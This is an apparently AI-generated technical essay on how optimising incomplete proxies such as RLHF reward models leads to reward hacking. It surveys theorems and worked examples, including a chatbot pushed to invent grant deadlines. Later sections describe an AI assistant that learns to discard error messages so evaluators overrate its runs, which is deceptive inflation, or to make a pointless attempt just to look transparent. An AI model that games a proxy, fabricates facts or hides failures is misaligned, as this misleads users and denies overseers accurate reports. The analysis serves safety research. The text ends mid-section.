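# Reducing the damage from an incomplete proxy for human judgement: guarantees and costs

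## What a proxy objective is and how optimising it fails

A proxy objective is a score that people optimise in place of what they want, because they can compute the score but not the goal itself. Schools do this with exam results and universities with citation counts. The practice is nearly universal in AI because there is no formula for "a good answer". Developers instead collect people's judgements, build a score from them, and train a system to score well. The score leaves things out, so with enough training the system may keep improving its score while getting worse for the people who use it. This effect is called Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure). The law does not always hold. Whether optimising a particular proxy does harm depends on what the proxy leaves out and what the system gives up to raise it, and in some cases it does no harm.

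### From judgements to a trained system

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. A student asks how she will pay for it, and the chatbot could give any of a huge number of answers. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer, given the question. The *true objective*, which nobody observes in full, is what the people concerned want from the chatbot, written as a reward $r^*(x,y)$ for giving answer $y$ to question $x$. Presumably they want students to attend a college that suits them and that they can afford.

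Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works around this in three steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The company starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, called the *base policy*, $\pi_0$. It then shows people pairs of answers, asks which they prefer, and trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. Finally, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the company adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

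The middle step needs some assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The resulting score, $\hat r(x,y)$, is the *proxy*. The last step usually maximises the proxy's average minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

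RLHF is now one part of what Lambert calls "post-training", alongside learning from example answers and reinforcement learning against automatic checks such as unit tests. Adding these methods doesn't remove the problem of imperfect proxies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a check on the final answer ignores how the system reached it, and that an AI judge has its own blind spots. A proxy can therefore be a reward model, a test suite or an AI judge.

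### What the feedback leaves out

Feedback can be incomplete in four ways, which are worth distinguishing because fixing one may leave the others unchanged.

Some things that people care about never enter the feedback. The company asks its customers whether an answer was helpful, but not whether they are in debt years later, which would take too long to find out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes this as an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. The attributes left out are the ones that are hard to measure. In the paper's example of a service that recommends content, advertising revenue is easy to measure, the quality of people's engagement takes some effort, and the well-being of the community is extremely hard, so the designers include only the first two in the proxy.

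Evaluators may also care about the right thing but be unable to see it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that ChatGPT users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages behind an answer. Their worked example is an assistant that installs software and can discard error messages. A user who takes a log without errors to mean that the installation succeeded will prefer a run in which the assistant hid the failure, and training on that preference makes hiding more common. The college chatbot has the same problem if it quotes a grant deadline from a page that the student never opens. Collecting more comparisons of this kind won't help, because Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, RLHF favours the policy that looks best to the evaluators, given what they believe happens out of sight.

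Comparisons also leave out who is answering and how strongly they feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and find the paragraph a small waste of time, with a value of −1, while the other 20% value it at +20. (The values are illustrative; the 80% comes from the paper.) On average the paragraph adds 3.2, but the answer without it wins four comparisons out of five, so it gets the higher score and the chatbot stops mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues show more generally that standard preference learning ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that uses the average probability of winning against the alternatives and ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another. They attribute this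 to hidden context, which here is the customer's income. It affects the choice, but the reward model receives only the question and the answers.

Even when every comparison comes from one person, the comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares an answer that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that replaces dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better version nearly every time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry gives the two improvements the same weight. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using such comparisons alone can pick the most preferred model available for every possible set of preferences. This matters in practice because training trades answers off against each other, at rates the raters did not set. When they followed 100 validation examples through a training run,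 the overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts finished with a higher loss than at the start.

The last gap is in coverage, because the data contain too little of what the trained system will do. People compared answers from the base policy or a mixture of older policies, but the new policy writes different answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may extend the pattern to lengths at which it no longer holds. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that reward models do get worse on unfamiliar preference data, but its datasets differed in prompts, response styles and labelling policies all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the decline. Fresh comparisons of the new policy's own answers would narrow this gap, but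 would not fix the problems in the examples of the debt, the unopened web page and the customer's income.

### How much a policy loses, and how far it has moved

To compare remedies one needs to measure two things, the loss in true reward and the distance from the base policy. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of policy $\pi$ over the questions it receives. Its *regret* against a comparison policy $\pi_c$ is

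$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = J(\pi_c) - J(\pi).$$

Regret depends on the comparison policy. Zero regret against the best possible policy means that no policy could do better, while zero regret against the base policy means only that training did no harm on average. A claim of "low regret" means very little unless the comparison policy is stated.

For distance, the standard quantity in RLHF is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler, in full), the average log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. Both averages run over answers from the new policy:

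$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right],\qquad \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]-1.$$

Some papers put a factor of one half in front of the chi-squared. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage by the average ratio without the subtraction.

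Suppose the base policy invents a deadline in 1% of its answers and the new policy in 10%, and that the two are otherwise alike. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=0.1\ln\frac{0.10}{0.01}+0.9\ln\frac{0.90}{0.99}\approx 0.14,$$

$$\chi^2=0.1\times\frac{0.10}{0.01}+0.9\times\frac{0.90}{0.99}-1\approx 0.82.$$

If the invention is much rarer at the start, appearing in one answer in 10,000, and the new policy again produces it in 10% of answers, the KL divergence rises to about 0.60 and the chi-squared divergence to about 100. KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, which turns a thousandfold increase into a factor of about seven, whereas chi-squared uses the ratio itself.

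Chi-squared matters for coverage because it limits how wrong the proxy can become. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers by its root-mean-square error on the training data multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where the chi-squared compares the new policy's answers with those data. Suppose the training error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the data came from the base policy. The average error can then reach only about 0.013 in the first case, but 0.10 in the second. For example, a reward model that is wrong by the full scale about invented deadlines and perfect otherwise would have a training error of 0.01, because so few of the training answers contain one. Its average error would rise to 0.10 once a tenth of the answers did. However, the bound uses training error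 measured against the true reward, which, as Tang and colleagues note, comparisons typically don't reveal.

### When the gap is harmless and when it is not

An imperfect proxy does not always do damage. Suppose the chatbot draws 100 answers to the student's question and sends the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n sampling* that involves no training. Each score is the answer's true value plus an error, where value and error are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer has an expected score of about 3.55. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, so half of this expected score comes from true value. The winning answer's expected true value is therefore about 1.77,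 compared with 0 for an answer picked at random.

With 1,000 draws the expected score is 4.58 and the expected true value is 2.29. A company that took the scores literally would think it had gained twice as much as it had, but the gain is real and grows with every increase in $n$. There is a gain even when the error is large. In the general formula from Gao and colleagues, the true value's share of the expected score equals its share of the variance, so if the error has three times the standard deviation of the value, the best of 100 draws has an expected score of 7.93 and an expected true value of 0.79.

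That calculation depends on the normal distribution, which makes huge errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the values, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower value. Those scores come mostly from large errors. Even so, as long as the error is independent of the value, choosing the highest score can erase the gain from selection but can't leave the company worse off on average than choosing at random, because a more valuable answer always has a better chance of getting the highest score.

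Optimising a proxy can leave the true value below its starting point only if the proxy's error is related to that value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the largest errors occur on the worst outcomes, and the expected true value falls without limit as selection gets stricter. When error and value are related, thin tails in the error don't prevent a decline. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

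Optimising a proxy most commonly does harm by using up something people value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommendation service, the designers care about the sum of four attributes: revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Users' attention is finite, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and the service starts at 3 on each of these and 6.4 on each of the others, for a true total of 18.8. Optimisation at first raises the two counted attributes and lowers the other two until all four are at 5, where the true total is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is then only 10, and further optimisation can raise it to 14.1, with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero. The true total is then also 14.1, well below the initial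 18.8.

*Overoptimisation* is the stretch beyond the peak, where the proxy still rises but the true objective falls. In this example it begins when the proxy passes 10. Once the proxy passes about 12.8, the service is worse than it was before optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls this *reward hacking*, because the proxy correlated with the true objective on the base policy's behaviour, but optimising it led to a worse result than the base policy's. Neither point can be detected from the proxy alone. Independent normal noise can't produce such a curve. Gao and colleagues measured scores that rose and then fell, and concluded that something else had to be at work in their reward models.

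A developer worried about that curve can choose from many remedies and compare them by what they guarantee, what they assume and what they cost. Best-of-100 with normal errors guarantees a better answer on average, assuming that the errors are independent of the value and have thin tails, which the scores alone can't confirm. It requires generating a hundred answers for every one that the student reads.

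## Choosing a guarantee that can be had

Before releasing a trained policy, a developer would like a guarantee about its true reward. Such a guarantee compares the policy with a benchmark, such as the best possible policy or the policy the developer started with. Harder benchmarks require more knowledge of where the proxy is wrong, and several theorems show that the hardest ones require more than a developer can normally find out. It therefore helps to decide which guarantee to aim for before choosing a method.

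### Four guarantees, from strongest to weakest

The strongest guarantee a developer could ask for is that the trained policy $\hat\pi$ comes within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best possible policy, so that $J(\hat\pi)\ge\max_\pi J(\pi)-\varepsilon$. For the college chatbot, this means no other way of answering would serve students noticeably better on average. This guarantee would require the proxy to be accurate for every kind of answer that could score well, including kinds no rater has seen.

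A more modest guarantee is *small regret against a well-covered comparison policy*. Suppose the base policy already gives a careful, correct answer to 40% of questions about grants. The feedback then contains plenty of these answers, so the reward model can probably learn their value, and the developer can hope to do about as well as a policy that always answers this way. The guarantee does not extend to a brilliant kind of answer that the base policy almost never gives. The coverage required also depends on the method. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), the regret bound for simply maximising the fitted reward depends on coverage of every answer that some candidate reward function would rank first, while the bound for a cautious method depends only on coverage of the best policy. Poor coverage can make such a bound worthless. For example, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a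 bound in which the error term has a limit but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large.

A weaker guarantee is that the learned policy is *no worse than the base policy*, $J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi_0)$, which rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. When the feedback is on the base policy's own answers, the data cover no other policy better, so this guarantee is easier to achieve than matching a policy whose answers are rare in the data. However, it applies only to average performance, so a chatbot could meet it while serving the poorest fifth of its students worse than before.

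The weakest guarantee is a *cap on expected harm*. If the new policy never makes any answer more than $k$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, each harmful answer contributes at most $k$ times as much harm as before. For any harm $h$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[h]\le k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h].$$

With $k=10$, a chatbot whose base policy invents a deadline in one answer in 10,000 would do so in at most one in 1,000 under the new policy. The developer does not need to know the true objective, or even which harms to worry about, for this bound to hold. However, the cap does not guarantee any benefit, and the new policy can be worse than the base policy.

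Not every guarantee in the ranking includes the weaker ones. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the base policy, so a guarantee about the best policy nearly includes one about the base policy. But a policy can raise the average reward while making a rare disaster more common, so a developer who worries about disasters may want the cap as well as a guarantee about the average.

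### Optimising an incomplete proxy to the end

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a developer who fixes an incomplete proxy and optimises it fully leaves people worse off than they were at the start. Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$. People value all of them, so utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. Resources are limited by the constraint $c(s)\le 0$, where $c$ also rises with each attribute, so at some point having more of one attribute means having less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

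The designers write a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J<L$. An optimiser then changes the world gradually within the resource limit. The proxy eventually reaches its highest possible value or, if there is none, keeps increasing forever. The model assumes nothing else about the route the optimiser takes.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If diversity of content were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed attention to increase revenue, which would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be bad. People may not mind it if the floors are comfortable.

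Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. The first is that, for every utility level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. For each $u$, if the attribute's lowest possible value is below a threshold that depends on $u$, full optimisation ends with a utility of $u$ or less.

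The proof starts with the acceptable states, those with utility of at least $u$. They form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, the optimiser can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. The proxy's maximum therefore lies outside the acceptable states. The proof holds for any choice of counted attributes that omits at least one.

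Two small cases show what compactness does. In both, a service has only revenue $a$ and community well-being $d$, utility is $a+d$, and the proxy counts only revenue. If the limit is $a+d\le 10$, revenue can rise to 1,000 while well-being falls to −990, and utility stays at 10. The acceptable states form an endless strip, so the set isn't compact, and the proxy does no harm. If the limit is instead $e^a+e^d\le 20$, utility is highest, at 4.6, when both attributes equal 2.3. Revenue can never exceed 3.0, and as it approaches that value, each further small increase requires a larger drop in well-being than the last. Utility is about −7 when well-being is −10, and about −97 when well-being is −100. Raising revenue past the best point adds at most 0.7 to the proxy, while utility falls without limit.

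Some proxies are still unsafe when compactness fails. Under the one-for-one limit, if people valued well-being twice as much as revenue, each step towards more revenue would lose one unit of utility, and the steps would never end. The theorem guarantees only that, without compactness, some proxy and some way of maximising it will keep bringing utility back to an acceptable level.

The earlier recommendation service, with its four attributes and its proxy of revenue plus engagement quality, shows the same mechanism on a finite scale. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a service that starts with high diversity and well-being, but they give no starting values and no floor. For illustration, take a start of 1 for each counted attribute and 6.5 for each of the others, with a floor of zero for all four. The start leaves some attention unused, since the squares add up to only 86.5 out of the permitted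 100. If the optimiser treats the two counted attributes alike and wastes nothing, the service passes through these states:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 15.00 |
| Spare attention used up | 2.78 | 6.50 | 5.57 | 18.57 |
| Highest utility | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 99% of the highest proxy | 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
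| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The turning point depends on each attribute's *sensitivity*, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define as the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. In this example it is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.077 for diversity, so moving attention from diversity to revenue gains much more utility than it loses. The sensitivities are equal when all four attributes are at 5. Moving more attention to revenue after that lowers utility but still raises the proxy. This pattern arises when an attribute has diminishing returns or when each further increase takes more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given some technical conditions, the compactness condition holds when all sensitivities fall towards zero as attributes grow. Most things people care about have diminishing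 returns, so the condition seems easy to meet.

The requirement about the floor matters just as much. Utility drops below its initial 15 only when the proxy passes 14.11, which is 99.8% of its maximum, and by then diversity and well-being have each fallen below 0.44. A rule that kept both above 0.5 would have left the service better off than it began, even after full optimisation. Adding a third attribute to the proxy would also have done so, because the three counted attributes would end at 5.77 each, for a utility of 17.3.

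The theorem therefore applies to a developer who optimises a fixed, incomplete proxy to the limit, but it does not rule out improvement for one who stops early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that utility can improve if the optimiser holds the omitted attributes constant, or if people keep revising the proxy during optimisation.

### A proxy that is safe to increase

Perhaps a better choice of proxy could avoid the problem altogether. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to increase by any amount and along any route. They call a true reward $R_1$ and a proxy $R_2$ *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

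$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*. A developer could then watch the proxy alone, since the true reward would never fall when the proxy rose.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the two rewards are unhackable. The kitchen can add only 1 to the true total, which is enough to cancel a one-room lead in the proxy but not to reverse it. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards become hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2).

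The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. For example, one robot might clean only the attic, and only half of the time, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, by 0.5 to 0, even though its true reward is lower, by 0.5 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their result applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy can be changed slightly in every possible direction without leaving the set. An unhackable proxy on such a set is either *trivial* (it gives every policy the same value) or *equivalent* to the true reward (it ranks all policies in the same order). The set of all randomised policies contains an open set. Discarding the bad policies doesn't help, because the result still holds for the policies within any fixed distance of the optimum, and for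 policies that are nearly but not fully deterministic.

The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum of its *occupancy measure* weighted by the rewards. The occupancy measure records how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. If two reward functions rank some policies differently, then some small change in behaviour raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and a set of policies that allows small changes in every direction includes that change. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem again from the slopes of the two value functions, and extends it to a system that has the right reward but a mistaken model of its actions' effects.

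The implications for a large language model are less clear. Possible long texts vastly outnumber the parameters in any network, so training can reach only a lower-dimensional slice of all conceivable policies, which contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues don't settle such cases. They give two examples of infinite policy sets without an open subset, and only one of them allows a useful unhackable proxy.

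The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, such as a handful of finished models from which a company will release one. Skalse and colleagues originally stated that for any true reward and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. To find it, they start with the true reward and change it gradually. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the reward at that tie is the proxy. For example, three chatbots with true values of 3, 2 and 1 might score 3, 1 and 1 on such a proxy, which no longer separates the second from the third but doesn't rank any chatbot above a better one.

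The 2026 paper corrects this statement by requiring that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line. Suppose that three chatbots mention the Pell Grant in 0%, 50% and 100% of their answers and are otherwise identical. Any reward places the middle one exactly halfway between the others, so a proxy that ties two of them ties all three. A proxy for these three can only keep the true order, reverse it or make them all equal. The same is true of any two policies, a case the original statement included. The 2026 paper describes the correction as minor, and it is minor for a varied list of models. A greater practical obstacle is that the theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy exists, and the proof constructs it from the true reward, which the developer doesn't have.

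It is fair to object that nobody needs an unhackable proxy, because the definition treats a tiny reversal like a catastrophic one and counts reversals between policies that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is "arguably too strict". They note that a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value is usually no threat, since an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a solution to climate change. They suggest counting only reversals larger than some $\varepsilon$, or weighting reversals by how likely they are to arise in training. They also cite an earlier experiment with hand-made proxies in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings, so a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking in practice.

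The theorem does not rule out a guarantee that the trained policy will be no worse than the base policy, because it shows only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, and that pair need not be these two. In the example of the randomising robot whose proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a base policy that cleans each room half of the time has a true value of 1.5. Maximising the proxy means always cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which has a true value of at least 2, so the owner gains even though the proxy is hackable. The guarantee is harder to give when the base policy is better. If the base policy cleans each room 90% of the time, its true value is 2.7, and a trained robot that always cleans the attic and the bedroom but never the kitchen would lower it to 2.

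### Low error in the reward model, high regret in the policy

In RLHF the proxy is a fitted reward model, and developers can at least estimate how well it predicts human judgements on new examples from the same source as the training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a good result on this test justifies expecting a good policy.

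A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The reward model's error is its average distance from the true reward on the data distribution, as a fraction of the true reward's range. A data distribution is *safe* for an error $\varepsilon$ and a regret $L$ if every policy that maximises a reward model with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ has a regret below $L$. A single reward model that violates this condition makes the distribution unsafe, even if training is very unlikely to produce that model.

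The good news is that if the data give every action in every situation some chance of appearing, a small enough error guarantees a regret as low as one likes. The trouble is how small the error must be. Lukas Fluri, in his own summary of the paper, gives a formula which, for a single question with one answer, reduces to

$$\varepsilon<\frac{p_{\min}\,L}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest answer in the data. If the rarest answer appears once in 10,000 and the developer will accept a regret of 0.1, the average error must stay below 0.000007 of the reward's range. The formula isn't overcautious either, since it is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. For a language model the requirement is hopeless. An answer of 100 words, each with a probability of one in ten given the words before it, has a probability of $10^{-100}$.

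Developers usually get the error as low as they can and then want to know whether it is low enough to rule out large regret. Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed error $\varepsilon$, some realistic data distributions allow large regret. This happens whenever the actions of some bad policy together make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model can then overrate those actions and still have a small average error, provided it is correct about everything else.

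Collecting the data more cleverly may not help. If there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies with no actions in common, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, no data distribution is safe, because at least one policy's actions must have a total probability of $\varepsilon$ or less in the data. For a permitted error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues think this is common for chatbots, which can give the same dangerous answer in many languages and styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space.

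Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for training that penalises moving away from the base policy, as RLHF usually does. If the error is small enough, the penalised policy is certain to have less regret than the base policy, unless the base policy is already the best choice under the penalised true reward. This guarantees an improvement on the base policy, but not that the result will be close to the best policy. For any fixed error and penalty, the regret can still be large if the worst behaviour is rare enough in the data. They prove a version of this second result for standard RLHF, with Bradley–Terry comparisons of the base policy's own answers and a KL penalty. It requires that every question has some bad answer which the base policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

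### A rare answer that the reward model overrates

A small case shows how the KL penalty can fail. A student asks the college chatbot when grant applications close. It can give the correct deadline, decline to name one, or invent one. The reward model is exactly right about the first two answers but overrates invented deadlines, which hardly ever appear in its data. The developer maximises the score minus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the base policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{\hat r/0.1}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

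| Answer | True reward | Score | Base policy | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct deadline | 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.12% |
| No deadline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 59.99% | 0.001% |
| Invented deadline | 0 | 2.5 | 0.01% | 99.88% |

The average error on the base policy's answers is $0.0001\times2.5=0.00025$, or 0.025 per cent of the reward's range. Yet the true reward falls from 0.70 to about 0.001, nearly the worst possible. The penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Always inventing a deadline incurs a penalty of $0.1\times\ln 10{,}000\approx0.92$, which leaves a net score of 1.58, compared with 0.91 for always giving the correct deadline, even though that incurs a penalty of only 0.09.

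An ordinary test would probably not reveal the problem. The reward model misjudges only the 0.02% of pairs that contain an invented deadline, and there is a 37% chance that a test set of 10,000 answers contains no invented deadlines. A stronger penalty would help here: raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces invented deadlines to 2.8% of the answers and raises the true reward to 0.86. But if the score for an invented deadline were 10, the average error would still be only 0.001, and the stronger penalty would fail as badly as the weaker one did. A developer who knows only the average error therefore cannot tell which penalty is strong enough. Capping all scores at 1 would also work here, because the invented deadline could then at best tie with the correct one, but it would not work on a harder question where the best available answer is worth only 0.6.

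Fluri and colleagues analyse the worst case, and Fluri writes in a summary that it remains to be seen how much of the trouble with RLHF in practice comes from it. A reward model won't necessarily overrate exactly the wrong answer, but optimisation searches for overrated answers, and it needs only one. If a question has a million rare bad answers and the reward model badly overrates one in 100,000 of them, there are about ten for the policy to find.

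The theorems also assume that training finds the policy with the highest penalised score, whereas real training learns from the answers the policy generates. In 100,000 attempts, the policy will generate an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 about ten times, but it will practically never generate one with a probability of $10^{-100}$ unless earlier changes to the policy have made that answer more likely. The extreme cases are therefore less threatening than the formula suggests, but the problem remains for answers that are rare in the data yet common enough for training to find, like the invented deadline.

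A cap on harm would have prevented this failure without any knowledge of the reward model's errors. If no answer may become more than ten times as likely as it was under the base policy, invented deadlines can make up at most 0.1% of the answers. The highest-scoring policy within the cap gives the correct deadline in the other 99.9%, for a true reward of 0.999. The cap sacrifices almost no true reward here because the base policy already gives the correct answer 40% of the time. If the base policy gave the correct answer only 1% of the time, the same cap would limit correct answers to 10%, and the true reward would rise only from 0.50 to 0.55.

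## Collecting the information that feedback leaves out

A cap on harm also limits the good that training can do. To get more benefit, a developer has to make the proxy more complete by collecting information that ordinary comparisons leave out. Some of this information is about the AI system's behaviour, which evaluators see only in part. The rest is about the evaluators, because a comparison doesn't record who made it or how much the choice mattered to them.

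### Judging a run from its log

Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI agent did. Call one whole attempt at a task a run, $s$. The evaluator sees an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s'\mid o)$, which gives a probability to each run $s'$ that could lie behind the observation $o$. If $G(s)$ is the run's true return (its total reward), then to the evaluator the run looks worth

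$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule, with this apparent return in place of the true one. A developer who fits an ordinary reward model to the choices therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$. Training on it maximises the average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the average true return, $J$. This holds even with unlimited data, provided the same run always produces the same observation. The model idealises evaluators, since real people don't average carefully over everything that might have happened. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from the same set-up for agents whose evaluators don't have time to review whole runs.

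Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which evaluators overestimate the runs of policy $\pi$, and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error than the reference and also looks better, with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference but also a lower true return, because it gives up something of value to make a good impression. Their example is a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

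Their Theorem 4.5 states that if RLHF goes wrong in this setting, it must go wrong in at least one of these two ways. More exactly, take a policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return, and one that is best by true return but not by apparent return. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The proof is short, because the definitions give

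$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

The policy that RLHF selects looks better to evaluators than the best policy but is worse, so $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$ must be larger for the selected policy. Evaluators must overestimate it more than they do the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

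### A hidden installation error

In the example of the assistant that can discard error messages, much depends on how suspicious the evaluator is. The assistant first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. If the assistant hides a failure by discarding the error message, the failure subtracts $5+r$ instead of 5, where $r$ measures how much the user minds the concealment.

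A log that confirms the drivers but contains nothing about CUDA now has two explanations. The assistant may have stopped, for a return of 1, or it may have failed and hidden the error, for a return of $-4-r$. Let $q$ be the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth $1-q(5+r)$, while a failure in plain view is worth −4. Hiding the failure looks better than showing it whenever

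$$q<\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r=1$, the evaluator has to be at least 83% sure that a failure has been hidden before hiding failures stops benefiting the assistant. Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices, and the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

Greater suspicion is not a general cure, however. Whether it helps depends on how likely CUDA is to install, as these cases with $r=1$ show:

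| Chance that CUDA installs | Suspicion | Best behaviour (true return) | Behaviour that RLHF selects (true return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Try openly (3.5) | Try and hide errors (3.0) |
| 50% | 90% | Try openly (3.5) | Try openly (3.5) |
| 10% | 50% | Stop after the drivers (1.0) | Try and hide errors (−3.4) |
| 10% | 90% | Stop after the drivers (1.0) | Try openly (−2.5) |

In the last row the assistant ought to stop, but a suspicious evaluator reads the silent log as a probable cover-up. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. When success is this unlikely, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right behaviour, because attempting the installation with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping.

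If evaluators knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, they could work out its average return without looking at any logs, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. But training changes the assistant's behaviour, so even a well-informed evaluator's beliefs go out of date.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

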